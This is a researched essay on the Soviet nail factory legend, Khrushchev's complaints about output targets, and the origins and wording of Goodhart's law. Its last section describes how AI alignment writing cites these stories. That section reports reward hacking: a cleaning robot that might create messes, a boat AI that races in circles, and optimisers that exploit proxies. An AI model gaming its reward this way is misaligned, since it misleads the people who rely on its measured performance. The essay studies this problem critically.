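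The *Newsweek* passage is the best evidence for a real nail factory, but it is weak. It names a town but gives no manager's name, date or source. One user of the site suspects that the magazine repeated a joke without checking it. The lack of medium nails sounds like something a frustrated builder would notice, but anyone could also have worked out that detail from the two targets. No Soviet record of this factory is known. A complaint from the Construction Trust or a report in a Kuibyshev newspaper would do much to settle the question.

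The manager in *Newsweek* made ordinary nails in the wrong sizes, never a giant one. The *Krokodil* cartoon shows a giant nail, but no small ones and no change of target. The version people usually tell now, with thousands of tiny nails followed by an enormous one, seems to combine *Newsweek*'s plot with *Krokodil*'s ending. Somebody may have done this deliberately, or storytellers may have found the cartoon's ending funnier.

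Later writers differ on whether the story describes a cartoon or an event. Paul Craig Roberts, an American economist, wrote in a memoir about a famous Soviet cartoon in which the manager receives the Order of Lenin for exceeding his tonnage target while two cranes hold up the nail. Myles Kelleher's book *Social Problems in a Free Society* names *Krokodil* but describes one crane and no medal. A commenter on Skeptics Stack Exchange traces another version to the economist Robert Heilbroner in *The New Yorker* of 10 September 1990 and asks whether he said it was true.

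*Goodhart's Law and KPIs*, a 2026 post on the database blog Curated SQL, quotes a version by Alexander Arvidsson that leaves out the cartoon, and doesn't comment on its accuracy. Arvidsson dates the story to 1974, applies it to the whole Soviet nail industry, and reverses the order of the targets, so that the enormous nails come first. He gives no source in the quoted passage. The older versions don't mention 1974, and the *Newsweek* story was already 17 years old by then.

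| Telling | Target | What the factory makes | Place or date | Told as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Krokodil*, probably 1954 | Weight, by implication | One giant nail | None | Cartoon |
| *Newsweek*, 1957 | Number, then weight | Small nails, then large ones | Kuibyshev | Fact |
| Roberts | Weight | One giant nail | None | Description of a cartoon |
| Kelleher | Number or weight | Pin-like nails or very heavy ones | None | What managers would do, plus the cartoon |
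| The Hustle | Number, then weight | Thousands of tiny nails, then one giant nail | None | Old fable |
| Arvidsson | Weight, then number | A few enormous nails, then millions of tiny ones | 1974 | Fact |

In some versions, the planners then set a third target, based on the value of the nails, and the factory starts making them out of solid gold. People tell this version openly as a joke.

The shoe versions have slightly better support. Kelleher reports, with a reference, that one Soviet factory made 100,000 pairs of shoes for young boys instead of men's shoes in a range of sizes, because it could get more pairs out of its leather that way and earn a bonus. A user of Skeptics Stack Exchange also points to the memoirs of Meyer Kron, which describe a Russian factory that counted cut but unassembled leather as complete shoes. Neither factory made shoes too small for anyone to wear, unlike the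 one in the LessWrong version. Boys could wear the first factory's shoes, but the shops presumably needed other sizes more.

### Who set the target, and what it was worth

A gross output target was a single total that a factory had to reach in a month, a quarter or a year. The State Planning Committee in Moscow, Gosplan, drew up plans for the whole economy, and other bodies divided them among the factories. Until 1957 these were mostly industrial ministries, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then gave most of the work to regional economic councils. He described the arrangement in a speech to the party's Central Committee on 29 June 1959, which the Tbilisi newspaper Zaria Vostoka (1959) printed three days later. He said the council set a factory's plan and made sure it got its materials, and the factory's engineers and workers did the rest.

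The bonuses could be large. Khrushchev complained about a factory in Saratov that made gear-cutting machines. By 1955 designers had developed automated models that were 50% more productive, but the factory went on making the old model because changing over would have disrupted production. The regional council paid the factory's staff several hundred thousand roubles for exceeding the plan. The director, Zakharov, got 21,000 roubles, more than two years' pay for an average Soviet worker. Khrushchev thought the council should have cut Zakharov's salary instead.

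Managers usually got nothing for nearly reaching the target, so a factory that made 99% of its plan could lose the bonus. One that made 130% could expect a higher plan the next year. It therefore made sense for managers to finish a little above 100%, despite any setbacks.

Much did go wrong in Soviet planning. Tony Cliff, a Marxist critic of the Soviet system, cites an oil-industry plant in Baku whose plan changed 15 times in 1954. Managers also couldn't rely on their suppliers. Cliff says they responded by asking for more materials than they needed and by making everything themselves, "down to the bolts and screws". Both habits made the shortages worse for everybody else. He quotes Joseph Berliner, an American economist who interviewed former Soviet managers for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), to explain that hoarding was easy because managers paid no interest on their stocks,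 so excess materials cost them little.

### A hundred tonnes of steel

Suppose a nail factory has 100 tonnes of steel and 1,000 machine-hours for the month, and can make nails in three sizes. The figures below are invented. Small nails take more machine time per tonne because there are more of them to cut and shape.

| Size | Weight of one nail | Machine-hours per tonne | Price per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
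| Large | 20 g | 10 | 100 roubles |
| Medium | 5 g | 20 | 250 roubles |
| Small | 1 g | 40 | 300 roubles |

Suppose also that local builders need 40 tonnes of large nails, 20 tonnes of medium and 5 tonnes of small. Making these takes exactly 1,000 machine-hours (400 + 400 + 200), so the factory can supply them. The next table compares this mix with what the manager could report by making only one size.

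| Production | Tonnes | Nails | Roubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the builders need | 65 | 11 million | 10,500 |
| Only large | **100** | 5 million | 10,000 |
| Only medium | 50 | 10 million | **12,500** |
| Only small | 25 | **25 million** | 7,500 |

A manager does best by making large nails if the target is in tonnes, small nails if it is in pieces, and medium nails if it is in roubles. Medium nails bring in 12.50 roubles per machine-hour, against 10 for large nails and 7.50 for small ones, though different prices would favour a different size. None of the three targets makes the useful mix of sizes the manager's best choice.

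The manager in the *Newsweek* story made small nails when his target was a number of nails, and large ones when officials changed the target to a weight. He never made medium ones. He would have done the same in this factory, so the story is plausible, but not necessarily true.

This result depends on the shortage of machine time. If steel were the only thing in short supply, 100 tonnes of it would make 100 tonnes of nails of any size, and a manager with a target in tonnes would have no reason to prefer large ones. Targets by weight encourage heavy products when a factory can get extra material more easily than extra labour or machine time. They also encourage waste, since a manager with spare steel gains by using all of it.

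A real manager could usually meet the target without making only one size. Suppose the target is 65 tonnes, which the useful mix would just meet, and the factory loses 100 machine-hours to a breakdown. If the manager cuts all three sizes equally, output falls to 58.5 tonnes and the manager loses the bonus. But a tonne of small nails takes as much machine time as four tonnes of large ones, so the manager can still reach 65 tonnes by cutting small nails from 5 tonnes to about 1.7 and making 3.3 more tonnes of large ones. The factory then reports to the council that it has fulfilled the plan, though builders get only about a third of the small nails they need.

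The same reasoning leads to the giant nail if you ignore how factories make nails. A single 65-tonne nail with ordinary proportions would be about 19 metres long and 75 centimetres thick. No nail-making machine could produce it, so the manager would have to find a large foundry, and would have far more trouble than with 65 tonnes of ordinary nails.

The planners could fix the problem at the imaginary factory by setting separate targets of 40, 20 and 5 tonnes for the three sizes of nail. But Soviet industry made a vast range of products, and planners would have had to know how many of each every customer wanted and update the targets as those needs changed. Setting a single total is far less work. Even under a detailed plan, the manager could still save time by making the nails badly.

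### Chandeliers and armchairs

Khrushchev gave some real examples in his 1959 speech, starting with chandeliers. According to Zaria Vostoka, he told the Central Committee that factories had been making them heavy rather than attractive because planners valued the output by the tonne. The newspaper recorded laughter from the audience. Khrushchev said that the more a factory exceeded its plan, the more copper it used, when iron or wood would often have done. A contributor to Skeptics Stack Exchange adds that Soviet light fittings were notorious for tearing out of the ceiling.

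Furniture factories had plans set in roubles, and Khrushchev said this led them to make huge armchairs. A big armchair cost more than a plain chair, and the makers could add extra parts to raise the price. A factory making plain chairs would have needed to make a great many to reach the same total. He concluded, "everyone understands this, everyone talks a lot about it, and still the armchairs win". The armchairs are the real counterpart of the solid gold nail, although they were usable.

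He also said that planners set output targets for many engineering products by weight, so machine beds, the frames that hold the working parts, were twice as heavy as necessary.

A plan that counts finished machines has a different weakness, because a defective machine counts as much as a sound one unless an inspector rejects it. Khrushchev read out a letter from an engineer, Antilikatorov, who had received a new maize seeder from the Red Star factory in Kirovograd. The frame was twisted, four valve springs were missing, and several parts fitted only after he had filed them down by hand. Khrushchev remarked that Red Star had probably received a bonus, though he was only guessing.

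Khrushchev even mentioned nails, saying it was not normal for collective farms to make their own horseshoe nails in their smithies. He wanted the regional councils to set up specialised factories for bolts, nuts and rivets. This confirms that some farms couldn't get the nails they needed in 1959. He didn't blame a target for it, and the habit Cliff describes, of making everything oneself because suppliers were unreliable, would explain it just as well.

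Khrushchev had little reason to invent the faults he described in the speech, since he was the head of the government and was criticising a system he ran. But he didn't name any of the factories that made the chandeliers, armchairs or machine beds, or say how many there were. He had been to an exhibition of outdated equipment that some Soviet factories still had, and said the sight was enough to give you a heart attack. He was trying to shame managers into modernising, so he had a reason to choose the worst cases.

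Earlier in the same speech, he himself had reported with satisfaction that industry had reached 105% of its gross output plan for the first five months of the year, a total that presumably included the armchairs.

Khrushchev also complained about a problem caused by prices rather than targets. The state kept bread cheap, and meat was fairly expensive, so people in towns were buying bread to fatten their own animals. He ruled out raising the price of bread or lowering the price of meat, and suggested banning townspeople from keeping cows, goats and pigs. A badly chosen price can encourage waste just as a production target can, although economists often recommend replacing targets with prices.

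### What the economists found

Western economists had taken up the subject by then. Alec Nove (1958), in *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry*, used a term that caught on. A success indicator is any measure that superiors use to judge a manager's work, such as tonnes of steel or roubles of furniture.

In *An Economic History of the U.S.S.R.* (1969), Nove gives several examples. Steel mills made their sheet too heavy because their plan was in tonnes, and accepting orders for thin sheet would have put the plan at risk. Covering 1,000 square metres with sheet 2 millimetres thick takes 15.7 tonnes of steel. With 3-millimetre sheet, the mill can report 23.6 tonnes for the same area. Lorries made pointless journeys because transport plans were in tonne-kilometres, the weight of the load times the distance. A lorry that takes five tonnes on a detour of 100 kilometres adds 500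 tonne-kilometres without delivering anything extra. In *The Soviet Economic System* (1977), Nove adds the examples of sheet glass that was too heavy and paper that was too thick.

Nove himself calls such examples "semi-anecdotal". His source for the chandeliers and the furniture was Khrushchev's speech, as *Pravda* printed it on 2 July 1959. Nove writes that the factories made over-large sofas, but Khrushchev had talked about armchairs. The slip is trivial and doesn't affect the point, but it shows how easily details change even when a careful scholar cites the right newspaper.

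Michael Ellman's *Planning Problems in the USSR* (1973), as summarised on Skeptics Stack Exchange, describes a more specific case. A factory in Tambov that made chemical equipment avoided changing to better models because they were lighter and planners measured its output by weight. If a new model weighed 20% less, the factory would have to make 25% more machines to report the same tonnage. Ellman also describes a general problem with rolled metal. The contributor who found these passages suggests following up a 1966 source that Ellman cites, written by Zakruzhnyi and apparently in Russian.

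The Tambov factory made something customers could use, but it refused an improvement, as the Saratov factory did with its gear-cutting machines. This may have been a more expensive distortion than the one in the nail story, because nobody sees a machine that a factory has decided not to make.

### A joke, a report, or both

Some people who have looked into the nail story think it is a joke that came to be repeated as fact. The evidence for this is the cartoon, the lack of any Soviet record of the factory, and the details that later writers added, such as the medal and the date. Others think the cartoon exaggerates something that Soviet readers knew from experience. A user of Skeptics Stack Exchange argues for this view, saying that the artist could have started from a true story about a factory that made only large nails.

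These views are about different parts of the story, and both can be right. Contemporary records show that planners set targets by weight and in roubles, and that factories distorted their output to meet them. Khrushchev's speech alone establishes this for chandeliers, furniture and machine beds. For nails, the distortion is an allegation from the time that rests on one paragraph in *Newsweek*. The single giant nail appears to have begun as a joke, and only later retellings present it as fact.

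*Krokodil* and Khrushchev both treated the practice as familiar. The worker in the cartoon asks who needs such a nail, and Khrushchev used almost the same Russian words to ask who needs such armchairs. He may have remembered the cartoon, but the question is obvious enough that he could easily have thought of it himself.

It is much harder to say how common the practice was. Much of the evidence comes from Soviet officials and the Soviet press, who publicised the faults that the leadership wanted to correct. Klinova and Trofimov compared the complaints in *Krokodil* with ordinary people's letters about their managers. In the letters, people complained much more about theft, unfairness and rudeness, and hardly mentioned false reports of plan fulfilment. Workers may not have known about the false reports, or may have minded them less, especially if they shared in the bonus. Either way, the number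 of complaints about false reports in *Krokodil* is a poor guide to how many factories filed them.

A list of absurd products can also give the impression that Soviet factories made nothing useful. The day before Khrushchev's speech, a Soviet airliner, the Tu-114, had flown nonstop from Moscow to New York in 11 hours and 6 minutes, which making the aircraft heavier would not have helped it do. Khrushchev boasted about the flight to the same audience that laughed at the chandeliers.

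## Who wrote the usual wording of Goodhart's law

Writers on Goodhart's law often cite the giant nail. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, use the *Krokodil* cartoon as the classic example of gaming a target, though they call it "perhaps apocryphal". Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England in 1975, when he wrote his original sentence about controlling the money supply. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the familiar version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which she published in 1997. She credited Keith Hoskin, who had written something very similar the year before.

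### Goodhart's sentence

Goodhart wrote in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He named this "Goodhart's Law" himself, in the same sentence. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's Law*, he describes it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on "some limited empirical observation". He also remarks, in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, that he is better known for it than for "maybe hundreds of more serious academic articles".

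The economists Alec Chrystal and Paul Mizen took Goodhart's law seriously enough to write a 23-page chapter on its origins and meaning for *Central Banking, Monetary Theory and Practice*, a 2003 collection in Goodhart's honour. Goodhart credits them with having "dignified" it.

The regularity he had in mind was a link between money and spending. If people in a country usually spend about three times the stock of money each year, a central bank can try to limit inflation by holding the growth of money to, say, 5%, since it can expect spending to grow by about 5% too. But it has to decide what to count as money. In Britain the narrow measure, M1, was cash and current accounts. The broad measure, M3, added other bank deposits, most of which earned interest.

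According to Goodhart, each central bank chose the measure whose link with incomes had been steadiest. By 1975 many of these links had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the central banks had chosen.

Some of that could have been luck. Suppose five measures of money are equally good guides to spending in the long run, but one has fitted unusually well for ten years by chance. A central bank will choose that one. Its fit will then probably fall back to the average, even if nobody changes their behaviour, and it will seem to have deteriorated more than the other four without being any worse than they are. There is some evidence that people do react to targets, however. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, describes a study of several developed countries by an economist named Andersen. In each country,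 the measure that the authorities targeted had a different relationship with the economy from the others. (A different relationship isn't necessarily a broken one.)

Goodhart also seems to have misremembered the dates. To illustrate what had gone wrong by 1975, he quotes a remark attributed to Gerald Bouey, the governor of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." But Canada adopted its first target late in 1975 and dropped it in 1982, and Britain didn't announce one until 1976, after the British events behind the joke.

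### How the link broke in Britain

In *Competition and Credit Control*, Goodhart (2014) describes those events from memory and from the Bank's files. Until 1971 the authorities limited how much British banks could lend. The big banks also ran a cartel that fixed the interest rates they paid on deposits and charged on loans. In May 1971 the Bank of England published a plan to abolish the limits and the cartel, and to influence lending mainly through interest rates.

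The Bank's economists had checked whether imposing lending limits had affected M3 in the past and had found no significant effect. The Bank told the Treasury this, implying that removing the limits would not affect M3 much either. That was a reasonable inference from the figures, but they all came from years when the cartel was fixing interest rates.

The gap between the loan rate and the deposit rate turned out to matter a great deal. Take a company that has to pay a bill of £1 million and can either draw on its overdraft or use its deposits. (The rates here are invented.)

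- If the overdraft costs 10% and deposits earn 6%, the company saves £40,000 a year by using its deposits. It does so, and borrows nothing.
- If deposits earn 9%, the saving is only £10,000. The company may prefer to borrow and keep its deposits for emergencies.
- If deposits earn 11%, the company can make £10,000 a year by borrowing £1 million and depositing it, perhaps at another bank. Bankers called this the merry-go-round.

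In the third case, bank lending and M3 both rise by £1 million, although the company has bought nothing. If enough companies do this, M3 stops tracking spending. In a country with £30 billion of money and £90 billion of spending, the ratio of spending to money is 3 to 1. Another £3 billion of merry-go-round deposits would reduce it to about 2.7 to 1 without changing what anyone buys.

Under the cartel the gap had been constant, so the Bank's economists could not estimate what would happen if it changed. After 1971 the banks competed for market share by offering more to depositors while keeping loans cheap, and the gap was sometimes negative in 1972 and 1973. To leave banks short of funds, the Bank could require them to place "special deposits" with it. But the banks responded by bidding even higher for deposits, which made the merry-go-round more profitable.

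M3 rose by about £3.7 billion in six months of 1973, an annual rate of almost 30% and £1 billion more than officials had forecast. A Treasury note attributed perhaps a third of the error to the merry-go-round. Most of the error therefore came from ordinary borrowing, which was growing much faster than expected. Goodhart still maintains that much of the increase in M3 was artificial. M1 gives him some support, because it stayed close to what the earlier statistics predicted. In February 1971 he had advised the Bank to pay more attention to M1 because the reform was likely to distort M3, but the Treasury received only a weakened version of this advice.

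This differs from the cobra story because nobody was paying the banks to raise M3 or punishing them for doing so. The banks wanted customers, their customers wanted easy profits, and the link between M3 and spending broke down as a side effect. The special deposits best fit Goodhart's phrase about pressure "for control purposes".

### Hoskin and Strathern

For twenty years, Goodhart's law was used mainly by economists. Evans (1985) applied it to the United States in *Money, Output and Goodhart's Law*. The 1990–91 edition of *Pears Cyclopaedia*, a British household reference book, attributed it to how easily financial institutions "devise new types of financial assets".

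Hoskin gave Goodhart's law a much wider meaning, with no reference to money. In a 1996 chapter called "The 'awful idea of accountability'", published in a book on management, he stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". He thought people were coming to recognise it as one of "the overriding laws of our times". He believed it follows inevitably from accountability, the modern practice of holding people to account through written, quantified assessments.

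Strathern took it up the next year in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about the growing number of official assessments of British universities. She wrote the now famous sentence without quotation marks, as her own. Her example was that the more students expect a 2.1 (an upper second-class degree), the less a 2.1 distinguishes between them. She then wrote, "Hoskin describes this as 'Goodhart's law'", and explained that the name came from an observation about monetary control. Her fifteen references include Hoskin's chapter but nothing by Goodhart.

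The sentence is Strathern's, but she didn't claim the idea, and crediting her alone leaves out Hoskin. He had already written that a measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure, though her wording is easier to remember.

An early web page by a Cambridge mathematician, McIntyre (2000), correctly credits Strathern "following Hoskin", as Hood and Piotrowska do. But his essay *Audit, Education, and Goodhart's Law*, put on the same website that year, gives Strathern's sentence as a statement of the law without saying who wrote it, though he preferred a version from a 1999 BBC radio programme, "What's counted counts". A blog post, *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, quotes both sentences correctly but presents Strathern as summarising Goodhart, although she cited Hoskin.

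Others have given Goodhart words he didn't write. A lecturer complaining about exams in Times Higher Education attributes a slightly altered version of Strathern's sentence to him. In a talk on assessment, the education specialist Alison Wolf quotes another version of the law, which is closer to the original in that it keeps the word "control".

| Wording | Who used it | Whom they credited |
|---|---|---|
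| A regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" | Goodhart, 1975 | Himself, as a joke |
| "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" | Hoskin, 1996 | Goodhart, for the name |
| "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" | Strathern, 1997 | Hoskin, for calling it Goodhart's law |
| "Any measure used for control becomes unreliable" | Wolf | Goodhart |
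| "when the measure becomes a target it ceases to be a useful measure" | Times Higher Education | Goodhart |

Hood and Piotrowska credit everyone properly but misquote Goodhart as saying that the regularity will "start to collapse" instead of "tend to collapse".

### What changed in meaning

Goodhart's sentence requires two quantities, such as money and spending, that have moved together in the past. The link between them weakens when somebody relies on it to control one through the other. Strathern's sentence requires only one measure and somebody trying to reach a target for it.

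Goodhart doesn't see this as much of a change, and writes in his encyclopedia entry that Strathern "restated the same concept". One argument for this view is that every good measure depends on a regularity. Exam results are useful because pupils with higher marks usually know more, and teaching to the test weakens that link just as the merry-go-round weakened the link between M3 and spending.

But some cases fit Strathern's sentence and not Goodhart's. *Goodhart's law or duck shoving* (Young, 2025) describes surgical departments that are supposed to operate on patients within six months. At the end of six months, a department sends the patient back to the specialist for reassessment, and the six-month period starts again.

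Suppose 50 patients join the list each month and the surgeons can operate on only 40. The list grows by 120 people a year, and before long some patients must wait more than six months. If the department restarts the waiting time at each reassessment, a patient who has waited 20 months and was reassessed at 6, 12 and 18 months appears in the figures as having waited two. The department can report that nobody has waited longer than six months, however long the list becomes.

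Strathern's sentence describes this case exactly. Officials wanted shorter waits, set a target for waits, and got false figures. Goodhart's sentence covers the case only if one stretches "statistical regularity" to include an accurate record. Before the target, the recorded wait was a good measure because it was the actual wait, not because somebody had observed a regularity between two quantities. Officials also weren't using waiting times to steer something else, as the Bank of England hoped to steer spending by controlling money. Young's account is anecdotal, but Hood and Piotrowska cite research on a similar trick, in which hospitals blur the line between admitting emergency patients and starting to treat them.

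Strathern's own example is different again, because nobody has to cheat. If 80% of students honestly reach the standard for a 2.1, the degree still accurately records what they can do, but it no longer helps an employer choose among them.

Hood and Piotrowska describe another case, which doesn't quite fit either sentence. When a government creates a new category of "protected" spending, departments have a reason to put as much as they can into it from the first day. A department that spends £100 million on research and £15 million on loosely related administration may report £115 million of protected research in the first year. The figure can't cease to be a good measure, since it never was one, and there was no earlier regularity to collapse. Hood and Piotrowska argue that the law can still apply later, if the incentive to misreport grows.

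The later versions are also more absolute. Goodhart wrote that a regularity will "tend to" collapse, whereas Hoskin wrote "every measure" and Strathern allowed no exceptions. Goodhart has since helped to show why "tend to" is worth keeping. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) examines what happens when people know that an algorithm is judging them. Hennessy and Goodhart consider a statistician who builds a prediction formula from honest data and then applies it to people who can manipulate their answers.

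Their model works roughly as follows, with invented numbers. A bank scores loan applicants on a form, and each extra unit of some quality adds 2 points. Exaggerating by *a* units causes the applicant trouble and expense equivalent to *a*²/2 points. The applicant's net gain is 2*a* − *a*²/2, which is highest when *a* is 2. Everybody therefore exaggerates by 2 units, and every score comes out 4 points too high.

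The bank can correct this by taking 4 points off every score, which makes the scores as accurate as they were on honest data. Applicants go on exaggerating, because anyone who stopped would score 4 points too low. The measure has become a target and is still a good measure, although each applicant wastes the equivalent of 2 points on exaggerating.

The correction works only if the bank knows what exaggeration costs and that cost is the same for everyone. Suppose half the applicants find it twice as costly. They exaggerate by only 1 unit and gain 2 points, while the others still gain 4. If the bank subtracts the average of 3 from every score, the first group ends up a point too low and the second a point too high, and the bank can't tell which applicants are in which group. Hennessy and Goodhart acknowledge that in a related model, by the economists Frankel and Kartik, differences between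 people make it impossible to remove the error completely.

Wolf has a good line on why any of this happens: "People, unlike beams, do not simply lie there when they are being measured."

### Campbell, Ravetz and Lucas

If Goodhart's law means what Strathern wrote, Goodhart was probably not the first to state it. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort whatever it is supposed to monitor. People usually date Campbell's law to a 1976 paper, a year after the Sydney conference. But Jeffery Rodamar argued in the statistics magazine *Significance* in 2018 that Campbell deserves priority, since versions of his law go back to 1969.

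Campbell's law is much closer to what people now mean by "Goodhart's law" than Goodhart's own sentence is. In 1976 Campbell was already using the example of school tests, which "lose their value as indicators of educational status" once scores become the goal of teaching. He also treated the problem as a matter of degree, so a statistic may remain fairly reliable if little depends on it. He included the damage to the teaching itself, which Strathern's sentence leaves out.

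Nobody has a clear claim to the general idea. In *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971), Jerome Ravetz discussed how people doing subtle work can pursue their own goals at the expense of the task, though he didn't formulate a law. Nove had described the Soviet version in 1958, when he wrote about success indicators. Goodhart probably gets the credit because his remark was short and came with a name.

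The American economist Robert Lucas has a rival claim to the narrower point about statistical relationships. The Lucas critique, published in 1976, is that economists can't safely use relationships from past data to predict the effects of a new policy, because people will behave differently under it. The Bank of England's forecast for M3 is an example, because it relied on figures from the years of the cartel. Goodhart published first, but he acknowledges that Lucas's analysis was deeper. He thinks his own law is "rather more general" because it also covers officials who set a target and then ignore signs of manipulation so that they can claim success.

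### What AI researchers quote

Researchers who work on AI mostly quote Strathern's sentence. OpenAI, in its 2022 explanation of how it measures the effect, introduces the sentence as what Goodhart's law "famously says". That fairly describes how people use the name, and it doesn't attribute the words to Goodhart. One alignment paper from 2024 wrongly presents the sentence as a quotation from him.

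More recent work does the same as OpenAI. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi quote Strathern's sentence as "an adage in policy-making", without naming an author, in the abstract of *On the strength of goodhart's law*, a paper for a 2025 workshop on AI alignment. That description fits her sentence, which came from an article about university assessment, better than it fits Goodhart's remark about monetary statistics. Her sentence allows no exceptions, but they go on to discuss attempts to separate the cases in which optimising a proxy helps from those in which it does harm. Two of them develop the mathematics further in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025).

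A few later works use Goodhart's original wording from 1975. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant quote it in their 2018 paper, which divides Goodhart failures into four kinds, and Hennessy and Goodhart also use it to state the law.

A third version appears in alignment writing. The forum post *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* says that, by the "standard definition", a proxy "will cease to be a good proxy" once it comes under optimization pressure. This is plainly Strathern's sentence with "proxy" in place of "measure".

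The post then restates the law more precisely, in terms close to Goodhart's original. Somebody notices a statistical relationship between two variables and changes one, expecting the other to follow, but it doesn't. This happens when developers optimise a reward model's predictions too strongly. Goodhart's sentence about monetary control, which hardly anyone in AI quotes, therefore describes the problem more closely than the one about measures and targets.

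## How writing on AI alignment uses the stories

People who write about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, use these stories in three ways, and a single writer may use all three within a page. Some tell a story to illustrate an idea, in which case it matters little whether it happened. Some offer it as evidence that people often game proxies, which makes its truth much more important. Others go further and use it to predict what AI systems will do.

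### From nail factories to Goodhart's curse

A March 2010 post on LessWrong, one of the oldest that the forum files under *Goodhart's Law*, called the Soviet nail factories probably the most famous example of that law. The writer told the version with tiny nails and then giant ones, without giving a source or expressing doubt. The post is mostly about human organisations. The writer says that people laugh at the Soviet factories because their own societies are better run, but that the same thing happens at every level. AI appears only among the remedies, and the writer's favourite remedy is a proposal to give an AI the goals that humanity would choose after much more thought.

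Readers disagreed about whether the nail story was true. One called it a joke and added the solid gold nails. Another replied elsewhere in the discussion that the stories about tiny nails were true but not representative of Soviet industry.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a widely cited list of research problems, describes a robot that might do what the Delhi breeders supposedly did. If the robot earns a reward for cleaning up messes, it may make messes so that it has more to clean. The paper names Goodhart's law as one source of reward hacking, and predicts that the problem will become more common as AI systems and their surroundings grow more complex. As evidence, it cites the many different areas where reward hacking had already appeared.

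The cobra story became a technical term two years later. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divided the ways a proxy can fail into four kinds. *What is Goodhart's law?*, a page on the question-and-answer site AISafety.info, explains most of them with basketball, where height is a proxy for skill. A coach who picks only the tallest people will get some who play worse than slightly shorter ones (regressional). The very tallest people are often unhealthy because of their height, and play badly (extremal). Putting players on stilts makes them taller but no better (causal). In the adversarial kind, other people distort the measure for their own ends, as students do when they cheat because someone judges their ability by their grades.

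Manheim and Garrabrant use "cobra effects" for adversarial cases in which the person in charge offers an incentive. In their model, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the official measure, so a villager who cared only about farming now also cares about dead cobras. The incentive goes wrong when the villager finds a way to raise the measure that the officials had ignored, such as breeding cobras. If the villager breeds 20 cobras and hands them in with 5 wild ones, the officials think there are 25 fewer cobras in the wild when there are only 5 fewer.

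They also describe a "non-causal" cobra effect, in which the agent only selects from what already exists. The harmless snakes that hunters sold to the authorities in Bangalore are probably an example, since the hunters bred nothing and brought in whatever the clerks would accept.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the Delhi story "supposed" and its meaning "(supposedly) historical". Their definition doesn't depend on the story being true, and neither does their claim about AI that Goodhart effects matter more when more power goes into optimising a proxy.

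*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2019) relies more on the stories. Worley calls the Hanoi rats a well-known example of Goodhart's law and cites Vann's 2003 article, which few other AI writers do. Worley's version includes the tailless rats but not the rat farms or the smuggling. Worley then states as fact, citing Siebert's book, that a similar bounty in British India led to cobra farms. Worley adds that "additional examples abound" and lists online advertising, business profits and academic publishing.

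The argument then combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best-looking option to disappoint. Suppose a company chooses among ten projects, each worth £100, and its estimates are typically wrong by £20 in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will average about £131, so the chosen project will fall short of its estimate by about £31 on average, even though no single estimate was biased. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, which Worley cites, joins the two ideas and says that a powerful agent optimising a proxy will in effect seek out the places where the proxy is higher than the true value.

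Worley applies this to AGI, meaning AI with general abilities like a human's. Developers might keep whichever changes make the system look better aligned, or the system might adopt whichever model of human values best fits the behaviour it observes. Both methods select the option that looks best. Worley concludes that they "will reliably result in AGI that diverge from human values", and advises researchers to plan for conscious AGI, whose understanding of the world they could try to influence directly. The rat and cobra stories support only the first step of this argument, that measures go wrong when they become targets. Much of the rest depends on the optimizer's curse.

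### Textbooks, courses and surveys

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which argues that competition will tend to favour selfish AI systems, gives the fullest version of the cobra story in these works. It includes every part, even the release of the snakes. The paper calls the story an anecdote and gives no source. Just before it, the paper tells of a dog in Paris that rescued a drowning child in 1908, received a steak, and began pushing children into the Seine. It presents this story as fact, also without a source.

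The paper draws two lessons from the cobras. Agents may find a way to collect a reward without producing the desired outcome, and the designer of a bad incentive may have to choose between continuing to pay and making things worse by stopping. The second lesson depends entirely on the release of the snakes, which is undocumented. The paper then describes the AI that drove its racing boat in circles, and warns that more intelligent systems could find loopholes more easily.

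The online AI Safety Book uses the Hanoi rats in a review question that asks students for an example of Goodhart's law. The model answer says that paying for tails led people to cut them off, "increasing the rat population over time", but nobody measured such an increase.

*Reinforcement Learning* uses the cobra story to introduce a possible solution, the assistance game, in which a machine treats its user's wishes as unknown and infers them from the user's behaviour. Such a machine would take a payment for dead cobras as a clue that the British wanted fewer snakes, not as the goal itself.

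In its 2025 post, Synthesis AI doubts the cobra story and recommends Hanoi as a funnier case that certainly happened. But it exaggerates in saying that Hanoi was soon "full of tailless rats", since Vann told Gilbert that officials first noticed such rats outside the city. Synthesis AI also reports that Google DeepMind's *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* mentions cobras, though as a fable. The course's outline doesn't mention them, so this claim rests on the post.

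Synthesis AI uses the bounties to explain Goodhart's law but bases its claims about AI on experiments and mathematics. One example is a simple model by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in which a program recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have recently seen. The program underestimates how quickly their tastes shift. Its measure of success usually agrees with what is good for the user, but the settings that score highest on that measure are among the worst for the user.

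*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of how language models learn from rewards, repeats the familiar sentence about measures becoming targets and immediately predicts that any proxy used as a reward "will eventually be exploited once applying optimization pressure". This is a much stronger claim than Goodhart's, which was that a statistical regularity will "tend to" collapse when it is used for control.

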